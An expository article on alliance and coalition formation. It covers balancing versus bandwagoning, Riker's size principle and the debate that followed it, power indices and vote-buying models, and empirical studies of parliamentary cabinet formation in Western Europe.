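# Alliance formation among powers: balancing, bandwagoning and the size of winning coalitions

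## What theories of alliance try to predict

Alliance formation is the process by which independent powers join forces. Political scientists have studied two questions about it. The first is whether a power facing a stronger one joins the other weaker powers, joins the strongest, or stays unaligned. The second is how large a coalition grows before its members stop admitting more. These questions arise wherever several actors compete and none can prevail alone. Examples include political parties bargaining over a cabinet, states before a war, and now governments deciding whose AI chips and models to depend on.

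The answer to the first question affects much of foreign policy, as the political scientist Randall Schweller explains in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). If states ally against a rising power, conquest brings no net gain, and a great power can mostly leave distant regions alone because neighbouring states will deal with the threat. If states tend to join the winning side, a small defeat in a remote place can lead to the loss of one ally after another, so remote places become worth fighting for. Scholars have tended to hold the first view and practitioners the second. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, warned the US cabinet in 1947 that the loss of Greece to the Soviet Union would affect Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe.

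A coalition is a group of players who coordinate to get an outcome that none could get alone. An alliance is a coalition of states based on a promise of support, usually military. A power balances when it opposes the strongest or most threatening power, either by building up its own strength (internal balancing) or by finding allies (external balancing). It bandwagons when it aligns with that power instead, for safety or for gain. It can also try to stay out, by leaving others to oppose the threat (buck-passing) or by keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either (hedging).

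Theorists disagree about whether to define balancing and bandwagoning by power or by threat. For Kenneth Waltz, who brought the word bandwagoning into alliance theory in 1979, a state balances by joining the weaker side and bandwagons by joining the stronger. Stephen Walt redefined both words around threat, so that a state balances against the source of danger or bandwagons with it. A small state that allies with a distant, very powerful state against an aggressive neighbour is therefore bandwagoning in Waltz's sense and balancing in Walt's. Schweller objected that Walt's version considers only states under threat and so misses those that join the winning side for gain.

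The number of partners a great power can choose from depends on polarity, which is the number of great powers in the system. A system is unipolar if it has one great power, bipolar if it has two and multipolar if it has more. In a bipolar system, neither great power can recruit an equal, so each has to rely largely on building up its own strength.

### Four powers and a majority

Suppose that four powers, A, B, C and D, have strengths of 38, 27, 20 and 15, and that any coalition with more than 50 of the 100 points can decide the outcome and is therefore a winning coalition. No power wins alone, but eight combinations win. Four of these are oversized, meaning that they have at least one member they do not need. For example, A, B and C together have 85, but A and B would have won without C. The other four are minimal winning coalitions, which stop winning if any one member leaves. *The power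 of the largest player* (2018), a paper on voting games, formally defines a winning coalition as minimal if all its proper subsets lose.

| Minimal winning coalition | Combined strength | Spoils if members share by strength |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | 53 | A 72%, D 28% |
| A and C | 58 | A 66%, C 34% |
| B, C and D | 62 | B 44%, C 32%, D 24% |
| A and B | 65 | A 58%, B 42% |

The smallest winning coalition is the minimal one with the least total weight, which here is A with D. Writers on coalitions often use "minimum winning coalition" for both minimal and smallest coalitions. This is harmless when all members have equal weight, since any bare majority is then both, but it causes confusion when weights differ. B, C and D form a minimal coalition because they need every member to win, but they weigh nine points more than A and D.

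The size principle, which William Riker derived from game theory in 1962, holds that under stated conditions coalitions grow just large enough to win. Here it predicts an alliance between A, the strongest power, and D, the weakest. Balance-of-power theory predicts that the three weaker powers, B, C and D, will ally against A. The theories can disagree in this way only when there are at least four powers. If there are three and none can win alone, both theories predict an alliance of the two weaker ones, which is always the winning pair with the least combined power.

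The argument for keeping a winning coalition small is that the winners divide what the losers give up. If they divide it in proportion to strength, D gets 15/53 (28%) of the spoils in a coalition with A and 15/62 (24%) in one with B and C. A also does better with D than with anyone else, so each is the other's best partner. Adding C to their coalition would cut D's share to 15/73 (about 21%). A coalition of all four would leave D with the 15 it started with, because there would be no losers to take from.

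The case for D joining A is weaker if victory adds to the winners' strength, as when they annex territory. If A and D divide B and C, A ends with about 72 of the 100 points and D with about 28. D nearly doubles its strength, but it then faces A alone, and A can win without a partner. If B, C and D divide A instead, they end with about 44, 32 and 24 points respectively. Any two of them outweigh the third, so D is still worth having as a partner. D is hardly safe, since B and C could turn on it next, but each also has a reason to want D as an ally against the other.

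D gives up about four points for that better position. Whether it should depends on how likely A is to turn on its partner. If D would lose everything when betrayed by A, but would be quite safe with B and C (a generous assumption), a 15% chance of betrayal is enough to cancel the advantage of joining A.

Theories of alliance differ on whether winning ends the contest. Riker assumes it does, so a player need only consider what it will gain from the win. In balance-of-power theory, each victory sets the starting position for the next contest, and a state that wants to survive that contest will accept less now. Neither assumption holds everywhere. Riker's suits a parliament, where the majority hands out offices for a term and the losers keep their seats, but it does not suit conquest, which changes how strong each state is when the next coalition forms.

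The size principle sometimes predicts that weaker players will unite against the strongest, as in the American presidential election of 1824–25. No candidate had a majority in the electoral college, so the House of Representatives chose the president, with one vote for each of the 24 states and 13 needed to win. Riker's reconstruction, recounted in Gianluca Damiani's *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (2026), starts with 11 states for Andrew Jackson, 7 for John Quincy Adams and 3 each for William Crawford and Henry Clay. Jackson could win with any one of the others, and the others could win together, as with A, B, C and D. But Jackson with Crawford or Clay made 14 states, while the three weaker candidates together made 13, so the smallest winning coalition was the one against Jackson.

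At the next stage of the reconstruction, Adams has 9 states, Jackson 7, and Crawford and Clay 4 each. The pattern of minimal winning coalitions is unchanged, except that Adams is now the leader. The smallest is now Adams plus either Crawford or Clay, again with 13 states. Clay, who was excluded because only three candidates could go before the House, joined Adams. Adams became president and made Clay his secretary of state, an appointment that looks very much like a side payment, which is a transfer from one player to another to secure or keep membership of a coalition. Jackson lost the presidency but kept his following, and he took office as president in 1829.

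### Strength and bargaining power

Sharing the spoils by strength is only an assumption, and it is hard to maintain when players can offer side payments. B and C get nothing if A and D win, so they could offer D 35% of the spoils, keep 65% between them, and all three would be better off. A could then offer D 40%. Even if D accepted, its place would not be secure, because C might offer to join A for 30%. Every division of the spoils is open to some counteroffer. Riker conceded, in a passage Damiani quotes, that theory cannot predict which coalition will win even in the basic three-player game.

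Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had already offered a way of measuring bargaining power that does not require a guess about which coalition will form. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) they set out to evaluate the division of power in a legislature or committee in advance of any particular vote. Their index works by imagining that the players join a coalition one at a time. The coalition begins as a losing one, and at some point a new arrival turns it into a winning one. That arrival is pivotal. With *n* players there are *n*! possible orders of joining, and the index treats them all as equally likely:

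$$\text{index of player } i = \frac{\text{number of orders in which } i \text{ is pivotal}}{n!}$$

Four powers can join a coalition in 24 orders. If A comes first, its 38 points are not enough to win. If A comes second, it joins a power with 27, 20 or 15 points and takes the total past 50. If A comes third, the two powers before it have 47, 42 or 35 points together, and A again takes the total past 50. If A comes last, the other three have already won with 62. A is therefore pivotal whenever it is second or third, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so its index is 1/2.

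B is pivotal when it comes second, after A (two orders), or third, after C and D (two more), which is 4 of the 24 orders, or 1/6. C and D are each pivotal equally often. B has nearly twice D's strength but the same bargaining power, because any one of the three can complete a majority with A, and all three are needed to make one without A.

*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) defines the Banzhaf index alongside the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf index is based on combinations of players instead of orders, and measures how often a player belongs to a winning coalition that would lose without it. A is critical in this way to six of the eight winning coalitions, and B, C and D are each critical to two, so the ratio is again three to one.

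Small changes in strength can leave these figures the same or change them greatly. With strengths of 40, 30, 25 and 5, any two of the three larger powers can win together, and the fourth belongs to no minimal winning coalition, so its index is zero. In the original example, a power with a strength of 15 has the same index as one with 27.

Riker, in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), read the Shapley–Shubik index as a player's chance of being the last member added to a minimal winning coalition. This reading is exact when every player has one vote, but slightly inaccurate when weights are unequal. For example, when A joins third, after B and C, it completes a coalition of 85 that is not minimal, because it would still win if either B or C left.

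The earlier forecast also fails if partners share in proportion to their bargaining power, as measured by the index, instead of their strength. D then gets a quarter of the spoils with A, whose index is three times its own, and a third with B and C, who are its equals. The same is true for B and C, so all three do better against A than with it, even in the first round and without considering what A might do later. Shapley and Shubik designed the index to measure prospects before a coalition exists, so using it to divide actual spoils is a stretch. Still, the preference for A over B and C came from the sharing rule as much as from the size of the coalitions.

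### Three conditions to check

Before applying these theories to a real case, an analyst has to ask whether there is a threshold for winning, whether gains are zero-sum, and whether anyone can enforce the promises that hold the coalition together.

Riker defined winning by a threshold that the players take as given, at least half of the total weight. Parliaments have such a threshold, but in a war the generals find out only afterwards how much strength would have been enough. If B's strength turns out to be 34 rather than 27, A and D lose 53 to 54. Powers that cannot measure one another well therefore have good reason to recruit a spare member, and Riker expected coalitions to grow as information got worse. Whether a power can safely stay out also depends on what counts as winning. B and C together have 47 points, less than a majority but more than A's 38. If they only need to outweigh A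 in the field, D can pass the buck and let them fight A.

In a zero-sum game the players' gains and losses add up to zero, so each new partner takes a share of a fixed prize. But alliances often create value too, through trade among the members or by preventing a war. If C's entry into the coalition of A and D raised the total to be shared by more than 38%, both existing members would gain by admitting it, even though they could win without it. Damiani reports that Shubik, who refereed Riker's book for Yale University Press in 1961, objected that the zero-sum assumption fits only a limited part of a longer political relationship, though he thought much of the analysis would survive without it. Damiani also reports that Richard Fagen, reviewing the book in 1963, thought the assumption suited legislatures better than international politics.

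Enforcement matters most to the weaker partner. Riker used cooperative game theory, which assumes that players can make binding agreements, but no court can compel a state to keep its promise to an ally. A promises D 28%, and when that promise falls due, A holds most of the strength in the system. Among B, C and D, a cheat has more to fear because the other two can combine against it. D could demand some of A's strength in advance, but for the two to come out of the victory as equals, A would have to hand over 11.5 of its 38 points before the fighting began. A would then be weaker than B and would have to rely on D's promise.

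## The size principle and the five-player game that tested it

Riker's size principle of 1962 applies to zero-sum games in which the players can make side payments, have perfect information and are rational, which for Riker meant above all that they want to win. In such games, he argued, "only minimum winning coalitions occur". He also claimed, in a passage Damiani quotes in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, that in real political situations resembling these games, people build coalitions only as large as they believe will ensure winning. A single counterexample can refute the mathematical claim about games, but the empirical claim about politics is harder to refute because it depends on what people believe. Most of the argument over the principle concerned players of equal weight.

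### Why surplus members dilute the winnings

Riker took his mathematics from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They gave every possible coalition a value, which is the most its members can guarantee themselves if all the other players unite against them. The characteristic function lists these values. In a zero-sum game, whatever a coalition *S* gains, the players outside it lose. If *N* is the set of all players, then

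$$v(S) = -v(N \setminus S)$$

A coalition of everybody therefore has a value of zero.

The game at the centre of the later dispute has five players, any three of whom can win.

| Size of winning coalition | Its value | Each winner's equal share | Each loser's equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 10 | −15 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | no losers |

Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 have won and are thinking of admitting player 4. They would no longer collect 15 from player 4, and player 5, now alone, would lose 20 instead of 15. The coalition's winnings would therefore fall from 30 to 20. Split equally among four players instead of three, this would reduce each original winner's share from 10 to 5.

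Riker considered three shapes that the characteristic function could take among winning coalitions. If a coalition's value falls with each new member, only coalitions of the minimum size are "realizable", his term for coalitions that rational players would not reject for another one immediately available. The same holds if the value stays constant, since more members then divide the same sum. If the value rises to a peak and then falls, he ruled out only the sizes beyond the peak. In each case he compared the winnings of whole coalitions, but a single player's winnings also depend on side payments, and his critics attacked the argument on this point.

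### Uncertainty about strength

Riker used an example of 101 players to show why poor information leads to larger coalitions. Two blocs have 48 loyal members each, five players are uncommitted, and 51 votes win, so each bloc needs three of the five. Neither bloc knows what the uncommitted players will do. A bloc that makes offers to exactly three of them fails if one refuses, so Riker concluded that it would approach four or five. Damiani objects that a bloc with more money could make better offers to three players, and that Riker never explained why it would not.

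Uncertainty about members' strength can justify adding spare members to a coalition, but only up to a point. Suppose that three effective members are enough to win a fixed prize, that all members share it equally, and that each member has some chance of proving too weak to count. If that chance is 10%, a coalition of three wins 72.9% of the time and each member can expect 24.3% of the prize. A coalition of four wins 94.8% of the time, but each member can expect only 23.7%. If the chance is 20%, each member can expect 17.1% in a coalition of three and 20.5% in a coalition of four. A fourth member is worth admitting once the chance of failure exceeds one in nine. A fifth is not worth admitting even at 20%, because each member's expected share would fall to 18.8%.

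It also makes the empirical claim difficult to test, because an analyst can attribute any oversized coalition to poor information. Riker therefore looked at coalitions so large that their leaders must know they have members to spare. If the principle holds, those leaders should try to shed some of them. His examples included the Democratic-Republican Party, which had almost no opposition after the Federalist Party collapsed following the War of 1812. When Jackson became president, Riker wrote, nearly everybody claimed to belong to his coalition, which made it worth little. Jackson then drove some members out and confronted his opponents. Riker claimed only that the principle described Jackson's behaviour, not that Jackson knew it. But Riker picked these episodes himself, so they illustrate the claim more than they test it.

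### The fourth player's offer

Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, called the principle "unsound in general" and gave counterexamples. The best known uses the five-player game. Suppose that a coalition of four has formed and that three of its members are thinking of expelling player 4. Player 4 gets 5 inside the coalition and −15 outside it, so it would pay up to 20 to stay. It offers 6 to each of its three partners, 18 in all. The four members then have

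$$(11,\ 11,\ 11,\ -13)$$

which adds up to the 20 that a coalition of four is worth. The three partners prefer 11 to the 10 they would get without player 4, and player 4 prefers −13 to −15. The cost falls on player 5, who loses 20 instead of 15. Those five points are exactly what the others gain, three of them going to the partners and two to player 4.

Butterworth proposed a different rule, the maximum number of positive gainers principle. It limits how many players can gain, but allows a winning coalition to include others who pay to join. In his example, three of the coalition's four members gain. The rule therefore explains why a player might join the winning side and still end with a loss.

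Riker (1971), in *Comment on Butterworth, "A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions"*, replied that the example presupposes a three-player coalition worth 33, when the rules of the game make it worth 30. This does not fully answer Butterworth, because 30 is what three players can guarantee against the other two, and the rules don't prevent player 4 from giving them more. But Butterworth's coalition does have a weakness. If three players gain 33, players 4 and 5 lose 33 between them, when they could have limited their loss to 30 by standing together. Player 5 could offer player 4 three points to leave the coalition. Player 4 would then lose 12 and player 5 would lose 18, and both would be better off than in Butterworth's outcome.

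Player 5 can also try to win over the partners. In *Minimum Winning Coalitions Reconsidered* (1974), a rejoinder to Butterworth, Shepsle calculated that the excluded player has 30 points to bargain with: the 20 it would otherwise lose and the 10 it would receive as an equal member of a new winning trio. It could offer 12 points each to players 1 and 2, who would otherwise get 11, and keep 6. The problem for the size principle is that a similar offer can break up a coalition of three. Either of the two losers could offer 12 points each to two of the winners, who have only 10. Neither size is safe from every rival offer, so finding another such offer could not settle the dispute.

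### Objections and counterobjections

Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, argued that both sides had left out a solution theory, that is, a rule for deciding which outcomes count as stable. He started with von Neumann and Morgenstern's own rule, the stable set. One division of payoffs dominates another if some coalition prefers it and has the power to secure it. In a stable set, no division dominates another, and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside it. For the five-player game, Damiani, in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, gives Shepsle's stable set as

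$$V=\{(10,10,10,x,-30-x) : -20\le x\le -10\}$$

with any three players in the winning positions. The winners get 10 each, and the losers can divide their loss of 30 in any way that costs each of them between 10 and 20. Butterworth's division, with three payoffs of 11, is not in the set.

The stable set specifies payoffs but not the coalition that produced them. With payoffs of (10, 10, 10, −10, −20), for example, three players may have won 30 and left the other two to divide the loss. Alternatively, four players may have won 20 (10 + 10 + 10 − 10), with player 4 accepting a loss of 10 to belong. Except at this point and those that swap the players' positions, a coalition of four would receive less than its value. A coalition of all five always receives its value of zero. Payoffs alone therefore could not establish Riker's claim about size.

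Shepsle narrowed the outcomes further with a test adapted from the bargaining set, a solution theory that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced in 1964. One player objects to another by proposing a coalition that excludes the other, makes the objector better off and leaves no other member worse off. The excluded player can counterobject by proposing a coalition without the objector that gives every member at least what that member had before and matches the objector's offer to anyone they are both trying to recruit. An outcome passes the test if every objection to it can be met with a counterobjection.

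If the outcome is (10, 10, 10, −15, −15), player 4 might object to player 5 by offering 12 points each to players 1 and 2 and keeping 6. Player 5 could then offer player 1 the same 12 and player 3 the 10 it already had, and keep 8. Player 4 therefore gains no lasting advantage over player 5.

Shepsle found that the only outcomes to pass were those in which three winners shared their gains equally and two losers shared their losses equally, so the four-player coalition failed. He took this as support for the size principle under one reasonable solution theory, but his analysis covered only five players. Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith, in an unpublished 1975 paper that Damiani describes, also found technical faults in the analysis. One was that Shepsle let players object to members of other coalitions, whereas the original theory allows objections only between partners in the same coalition.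 Shepsle had acknowledged this difference in a footnote.

### McKelvey and Smith's proof

McKelvey and Smith replaced the exchange of objections with a simpler requirement, which they called coalitional rationality. Every group of players within an existing coalition must receive at least what it could win on its own. The size principle then follows in a few lines.

Suppose the payoffs in a coalition of four add up to 20. The coalition contains four different trios, and each trio could win 30 by itself, so each must receive at least 30. The four trios' totals must therefore add up to at least 120. Every player belongs to three of the trios, so this sum is three times the coalition's payoff. The coalition would need at least 40, but it has only 20, and no side payments can make up the difference. In Butterworth's example, the three partners who receive 11 each have no reason to complain as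 a trio, but player 4 and any two of them have only 9 together and could win 30.

The same averaging argument works for a coalition of any size in a symmetric game, which is one where a coalition's value depends only on how many members it has. Let *m* be the smallest winning size and *s* a larger one. Every group of *m* members inside the larger coalition must receive at least *v*(*m*), and this is possible only if

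$$\frac{v(s)}{s} \ge \frac{v(m)}{m}$$

Under what McKelvey and Smith called decreasing returns to scale, value per member falls as the coalition grows beyond *m*. The condition then fails and only minimal coalitions remain, even if the total value rises. For example, if three players win 30 and four win 36, the average drops from 10 to 9, and the fourth player stays out. The argument does not require a zero-sum game, so it partly answers the complaint that Riker's principle applies only to pure conflict.

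They also proved a result for simple games, in which every coalition either wins or loses and the prize is the same whoever wins. In such games, a coalition that meets their requirement is either minimal or includes players who would do just as well outside it.

The proof is sound, but it relies on coalitional rationality, which takes for granted most of what Butterworth had questioned. Under this requirement, any group that could do better alone will notice and break away, though real partners may be unable or unwilling to do so. Shepsle noted that Aumann and Maschler imposed the requirement in their early work on the bargaining set and that later work relaxed it. The requirement also doesn't account for offers from outside the coalition, so it implies that a winning coalition will be minimal but not that it will last.

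### When a losing player cannot buy its way in

Hardin (1976), in *Hollow Victory*, concluded that Riker's original argument holds without such an added requirement only for a narrow class of games, which he called supersymmetric games and their asymmetric counterparts. For symmetric games, his exact condition was that every losing coalition must be "flat", meaning that no member receives more than it would if everyone else united against it.

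Butterworth's game fails this condition. A player who faces the other four alone loses 20, but two losers who cooperate lose 30 in total rather than 40. Player 4's bribe draws on this 10-point saving. When player 4 joins the winners, player 5 loses its partner and falls from −15 to −20.

If two losers together lose 40 instead, a coalition of three wins 40, while a coalition of four still wins 20. Player 4 loses 20 if it stays outside, so it will accept a payoff as low as −20 to join. Even then, its three partners would share 20 + 20 = 40, which they could have won without it, so they gain nothing by admitting it.

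The condition suits a contest in which the winners take a fixed stake from each loser, however well the losers cooperate, but not a war in which the losing states can still protect one another, because a state that deserts them then has something to offer the winners. In Hardin's example, which is more extreme than Butterworth's, three members of a coalition worth 50 receive 26 each and the fourth receives −28. The three could win more than 50 without the fourth, but they would lose money by expelling it unless they could win at least 78.

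Hardin also looked at votes in the US House of Representatives and found that they overwhelmingly violated the size principle, with more than a fifth nearly unanimous. He inferred that the House does not generally play the zero-sum game that the principle requires. He doubted that either Riker's rule or Butterworth's applies to large bodies, although Riker and Peter Ordeshook had claimed in their 1973 textbook that the principle was especially useful for games with very many players.

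The evidence from a much smaller body, the US Supreme Court, was mixed. David Rohde had argued that even when all nine justices agree on a result, five of them may negotiate the majority opinion and leave the rest to write their own. Hardin found that Rohde's raw data did not support this. Rohde had separated cases that involved a threat to the Court from those that did not. Large and unanimous coalitions were more common than chance would predict in the threatening cases, and minimal ones were more common in the others. This is consistent with the idea that an outside threat makes unity valuable in itself, but Hardin pointed out that the division was subjective and that coalitions of eight and nine were also unexpectedly common in the cases without a threat.

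### Why a larger coalition can cost less

In 1996, Tim Groseclose and James Snyder gave a reason for oversized coalitions that involves neither uncertainty nor members who pay to stay. In their model, a lobby buys votes for a new policy while a rival defends the status quo. The lobby makes its offers first, and the rival sees them before deciding whether to buy back enough votes to block the policy.

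Suppose there are five voters, three votes win, and the rival will spend up to 6. The voters have no preference and vote for the status quo unless the lobby offers them more than the rival does. If the lobby secures three voters, the rival has to buy back only one, so the lobby must pay each of them 6. If it secures four, the rival has to buy back two, so the lobby can pay each voter 3, because any two then cost the rival 6. If it secures all five, the rival has to buy back three, so 2 each is enough. The lobby has to pay slightly more than these sums to be sure of winning.

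| Voters secured | Voters the rival must buy back | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

Each added member makes the others less useful to the rival, so the lobby can pay them all less, which lowers the price of keeping the coalition together. In Riker's game, by contrast, an extra member takes a share of the winnings.

Now suppose that the voters dislike the new policy and each needs an extra payment of *c* to vote for it. The total cost is then 18 + 3*c* for three voters, 12 + 4*c* for four and 10 + 5*c* for five. Five voters remain the cheapest choice while *c* is below 2, and four are cheapest between 2 and 6. A bare majority of three is cheapest only when *c* is above 6, the rival's entire budget. A richer rival raises both limits and so makes large coalitions more attractive.

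Groseclose and Snyder expected minimal coalitions to be rare. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks 2000) showed that one of their formal conditions for a minimal majority was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and repaired the result by assuming that the winning buyer does not bribe every member of her coalition. The five-voter example does not depend on that result because it compares the three possible costs directly.

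The result depends on the order of moves. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman objected that nothing prevents two lobbies from approaching legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder had argued that a coalition must often survive several sessions, during which its opponents can counterattack. An alliance that must last for years gives its rival many chances to make the last offer, while two blocs recruiting on the eve of a war may have to bid at the same time.

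Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested the model with people playing the lobbies, while seven legislators voted by fixed rules. The lobbies bought more votes than they needed, and most of the predicted effects of the rival's budget and the legislators' preferences appeared. The model did not predict the exact number and size of the bribes very accurately. It predicted behaviour less well when both lobbies had to move at once, though many of the same effects remained. The experiment supports the reasoning about buyers, but because the legislators followed fixed rules, it could not show whether real members would hold out for more, form blocs or break promises.

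### Theorem and tendency

McKelvey and Smith's theorem is the version of the size principle that still holds. Under it, a winning coalition will be minimal if value per member falls beyond the minimum size and no group within the coalition accepts less than it could win alone. Hardin showed that Riker's four conditions are not enough unless the losing coalitions are also flat.

The principle is weaker as a tendency, but it applies more widely. Shepsle thought that some forces "drive winning coalitions toward minimal size, but fail to keep them at that point". Members who divide a fixed prize have a reason to exclude anyone they do not need. They have less reason to do so when they are unsure of their strength, when an unneeded partner will give something up to stay, or when a rival can lure members away with a better offer. Parliamentary cabinets should show the tendency fairly clearly, since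 the parties can count one another's seats and know how many make a majority.

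## Cabinets in parliamentary democracies

Cabinets provide the best-measured test of the size principle. A cabinet needs parliament to support it, or at least not to vote it out, so parties that want to govern usually seek a majority of seats. Members of a party mostly vote together, so an analyst can treat each party as one player. There are also hundreds of cases, since coalitions are the most common form of government in Western Europe, according to *Coalition governance in Western Europe* (Bergman, Bäck and Hellström, 2021).

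### How many cabinets have members to spare

*Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe* (Improta, 2023) classified 698 cabinets from 20 countries between 1945 and 2021.

| Type of cabinet | Share |
|---|---|
| Oversized coalition | 31.0% |
| Minimal winning coalition | 28.5% |
| Single party with a majority | 16.5% |
| Single party without a majority | 13.4% |
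| Several parties without a majority | 10.5% |

Oversized coalitions were slightly more common than minimal ones, and almost a quarter of cabinets had no majority. In an earlier study of 17 countries, Paul Mitchell and Benjamin Nyblade put the share of minimal winning coalitions at 30.5%. Improta concluded that the evidence does not support Riker's prediction.

Oversized coalitions lead by only about 17 cabinets, however, and the lead depends on how one counts. Each cabinet counts once regardless of how long it lasted, so countries with short-lived governments have more influence on the total. France, Italy and Finland account for 205 of the 698 cabinets, while Germany accounts for 23. Single-party majorities also fit the size principle, since a party that governs alone has no unnecessary partners. If they are included, 45% of cabinets had a majority and contained no party they didn't need.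 They are weak evidence for the principle, though, because a party that can win alone has little reason to look for partners.

The differences between countries are much larger. Minimal winning coalitions make up almost 80% of cabinets in Austria and Germany, about 60% in Iceland and about 40% in Ireland. There are none in Malta, Spain or Switzerland. In Switzerland, the main parties have long shared the government under an arrangement called the magic formula. A rule about size alone cannot explain this variation.

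Improta also expected oversized coalitions to be more common in hard economic times, when parties want to share the blame. They were about as common as minimal ones in 1945–69 and 1990–2007, and more common in 1970–89 and 2008–21. This fits his expectation, but four periods are too few to separate the effect of the economy from other changes in party politics.

### Size and policy

Riker's players care about winning and about their share of the prize. Parties also want particular policies, which are harder to get with a partner whose aims are very different. Robert Axelrod therefore predicted in 1970 that parties would form minimal connected winning coalitions. A coalition is connected if it includes every party that lies between its members on the policy scale. A connected winning coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it disconnected or without a majority. Abram de Swaan's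 1973 theory favours the winning coalition with the smallest policy range, the distance between its two outermost members.

Suppose a parliament has 100 seats and five parties, placed on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The parties are V (18 seats, position 2), W (29 seats, position 3), X (8 seats, position 5), Y (22 seats, position 7) and Z (23 seats, position 9). They can form 31 possible governments, 16 of which have a majority. The table lists the five minimal winning coalitions and the coalition of W, X and Y.

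| Coalition | Seats | Policy range | Predicted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and Y | 51 | 4 | Riker |
| W and Z | 52 | 6 | None of the three |
| X, Y and Z | 53 | 4 | Axelrod |
| V, W and X | 55 | 3 | Axelrod and de Swaan |
| W, X and Y | 59 | 4 | Axelrod |
| V, Y and Z | 63 | 7 | None of the three |

W and Y could win without X, so the coalition of all three is oversized. Axelrod's theory still allows it, because X's position lies between theirs. W and Y already have to compromise across that gap, so if they admit X they give up some ministries but need not move the policy any further from either of them. Some of the oversized cabinets in Improta's data may therefore fit Axelrod's theory even though they contradict Riker's.

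Chua and Felsenthal (2006) report in *Coalition formation theories revisited* that 85 (79%) of the 108 majority coalitions de Swaan studied in nine countries were connected. This is far more than chance would produce. Only six of the 16 winning coalitions in the example are connected, and the proportion falls quickly as the number of parties grows. With ten parties, at most 55 of the 1,023 possible governments are connected. The result depends, however, on how de Swaan ordered the parties.

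Chua and Felsenthal also used these data to test Robert Aumann's suggestion, made in a 1995 interview, that the party forming a government would choose the majority coalition in which its own Shapley–Shubik index was highest. In the earlier example of four powers with strengths of 38, 27, 20 and 15, A and B each have an index of 1/2 if they govern together, because either can bring the coalition down. If A also admits C, it keeps its majority even if one of its partners leaves. Its index rises to 2/3, while B and C have 1/6 each. A leader could thus have a reason to include a partner it doesn't need for a majority, even when it is sure that the others will stay.

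The hypothesis is not very precise, since A also gets 2/3 with B and D, or with C and D. After the Israeli election of 1996, it selected 246 of the 739 winning coalitions that the leading party could have formed. It still made the fewest correct predictions of all the theories tested. Restricting it to connected coalitions improved it somewhat, but Riker's smallest coalition and the connected coalition with the smallest range both did better.

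### Comparing each cabinet with its alternatives

Sorting cabinets into types does not show how many alternatives the parties rejected. Martin and Stevenson (2009), in *The Conditional Impact of Incumbency on Government Formation*, used a method that they had introduced in 2001. For each occasion on which parties bargained over a new government, they listed every government that could have formed. If there are *p* parties, there are 2<sup>*p*</sup> − 1 possibilities. They then estimated how the features of a possible government affected its chance of being the one that formed:

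$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta\cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\cdot x_j}}$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* lists the features of government *i*, such as whether it is minimal winning, how many parties it has, how far apart they are on policy and whether it is the outgoing government. The model is a conditional logit, with the same weights *β* for every possible government.

The 2009 sample has 256 of these bargaining situations from 17 European countries between 1945 and 1999. Martin and Stevenson left out parliaments in which one party had a majority. There were 65,320 possible governments, or about 255 for each one that formed, which is the number of different combinations that eight parties can form.

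In the 2001 study, a minimal winning coalition was about twice as likely to form as an oversized one, other things being equal. The outgoing coalition was about six times as likely to form as any other. Hanna Bäck and Patrick Dumont later used much the same approach on updated data. A model using only size and ideology predicted the right government in 12% of cases, far more often than a random guess among hundreds of possibilities would. Adding whether a coalition was the outgoing government raised this to 32%, which still left the model wrong about two-thirds of the time.

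The outgoing government's apparent advantage arose partly because some parties are always easier to govern with than others. When Martin and Stevenson allowed for these differences, the advantage fell from more than six times to about two and a half times. After this adjustment, a minimal winning coalition was three times as likely to form as an oversized or minority one.

This preference is compatible with the low share of minimal coalitions in Improta's data, because there are usually many more possible governments of other kinds. The five-party example has five minimal winning coalitions and 26 other possible governments. If all 31 were equally likely, a minimal winning coalition would form 16% of the time. If each minimal winning coalition were three times as likely as each other government, one would still form only 37% of the time (15/41).

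These ratios are approximate because a conditional logit model assumes that the relative chances of two governments do not change when a third becomes available. That is doubtful when two possible governments are nearly the same, such as a coalition of W and Y and one of W, X and Y. *New Empirical Strategies for the Study of Parliamentary Government Formation* (2017) showed that the usual test of this assumption was biased against finding violations, and proposed a more flexible model.

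Parties have several reasons to renew a coalition. They know from experience what each partner can persuade its members to accept, and a new coalition takes time and effort to negotiate. The outgoing government also stays in office until another replaces it. But Martin and Stevenson found that the outgoing coalition's advantage disappeared if the partners had publicly quarreled or had lost seats at the election. Conflict between partners had brought down 78 of the 256 preceding governments.

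### Parties that prefer to stay out

A party may also refuse to join a coalition that needs it, as happened in Germany in 2005. In *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu quote a contemporary account of the negotiations. The Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) talked to the Greens about a coalition that would also include the liberal Free Democrats, but the talks quickly failed. The Free Democrats refused to join the Social Democrats and the Greens. This left a coalition of the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, the two largest groups in parliament. The coalition was minimal, since neither group had a majority alone, but it had more seats than any other pair would have had.

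Germany's Social Democrats lost support while serving as junior partner to the Christian Democrats, and after the 2009 election they were reluctant to join the government again. The Christian Democrats had 38.4% of the seats. Adding the Greens' 10.9% would have brought them to 49.3%, just short of a majority. They formed a government with the Free Democrats, whose 15% gave the coalition 53.4%. This majority was much smaller than one with the Social Democrats would have been, but that is weak evidence that the Christian Democrats wanted a small majority, because the Social Democrats had their own reasons to stay out.

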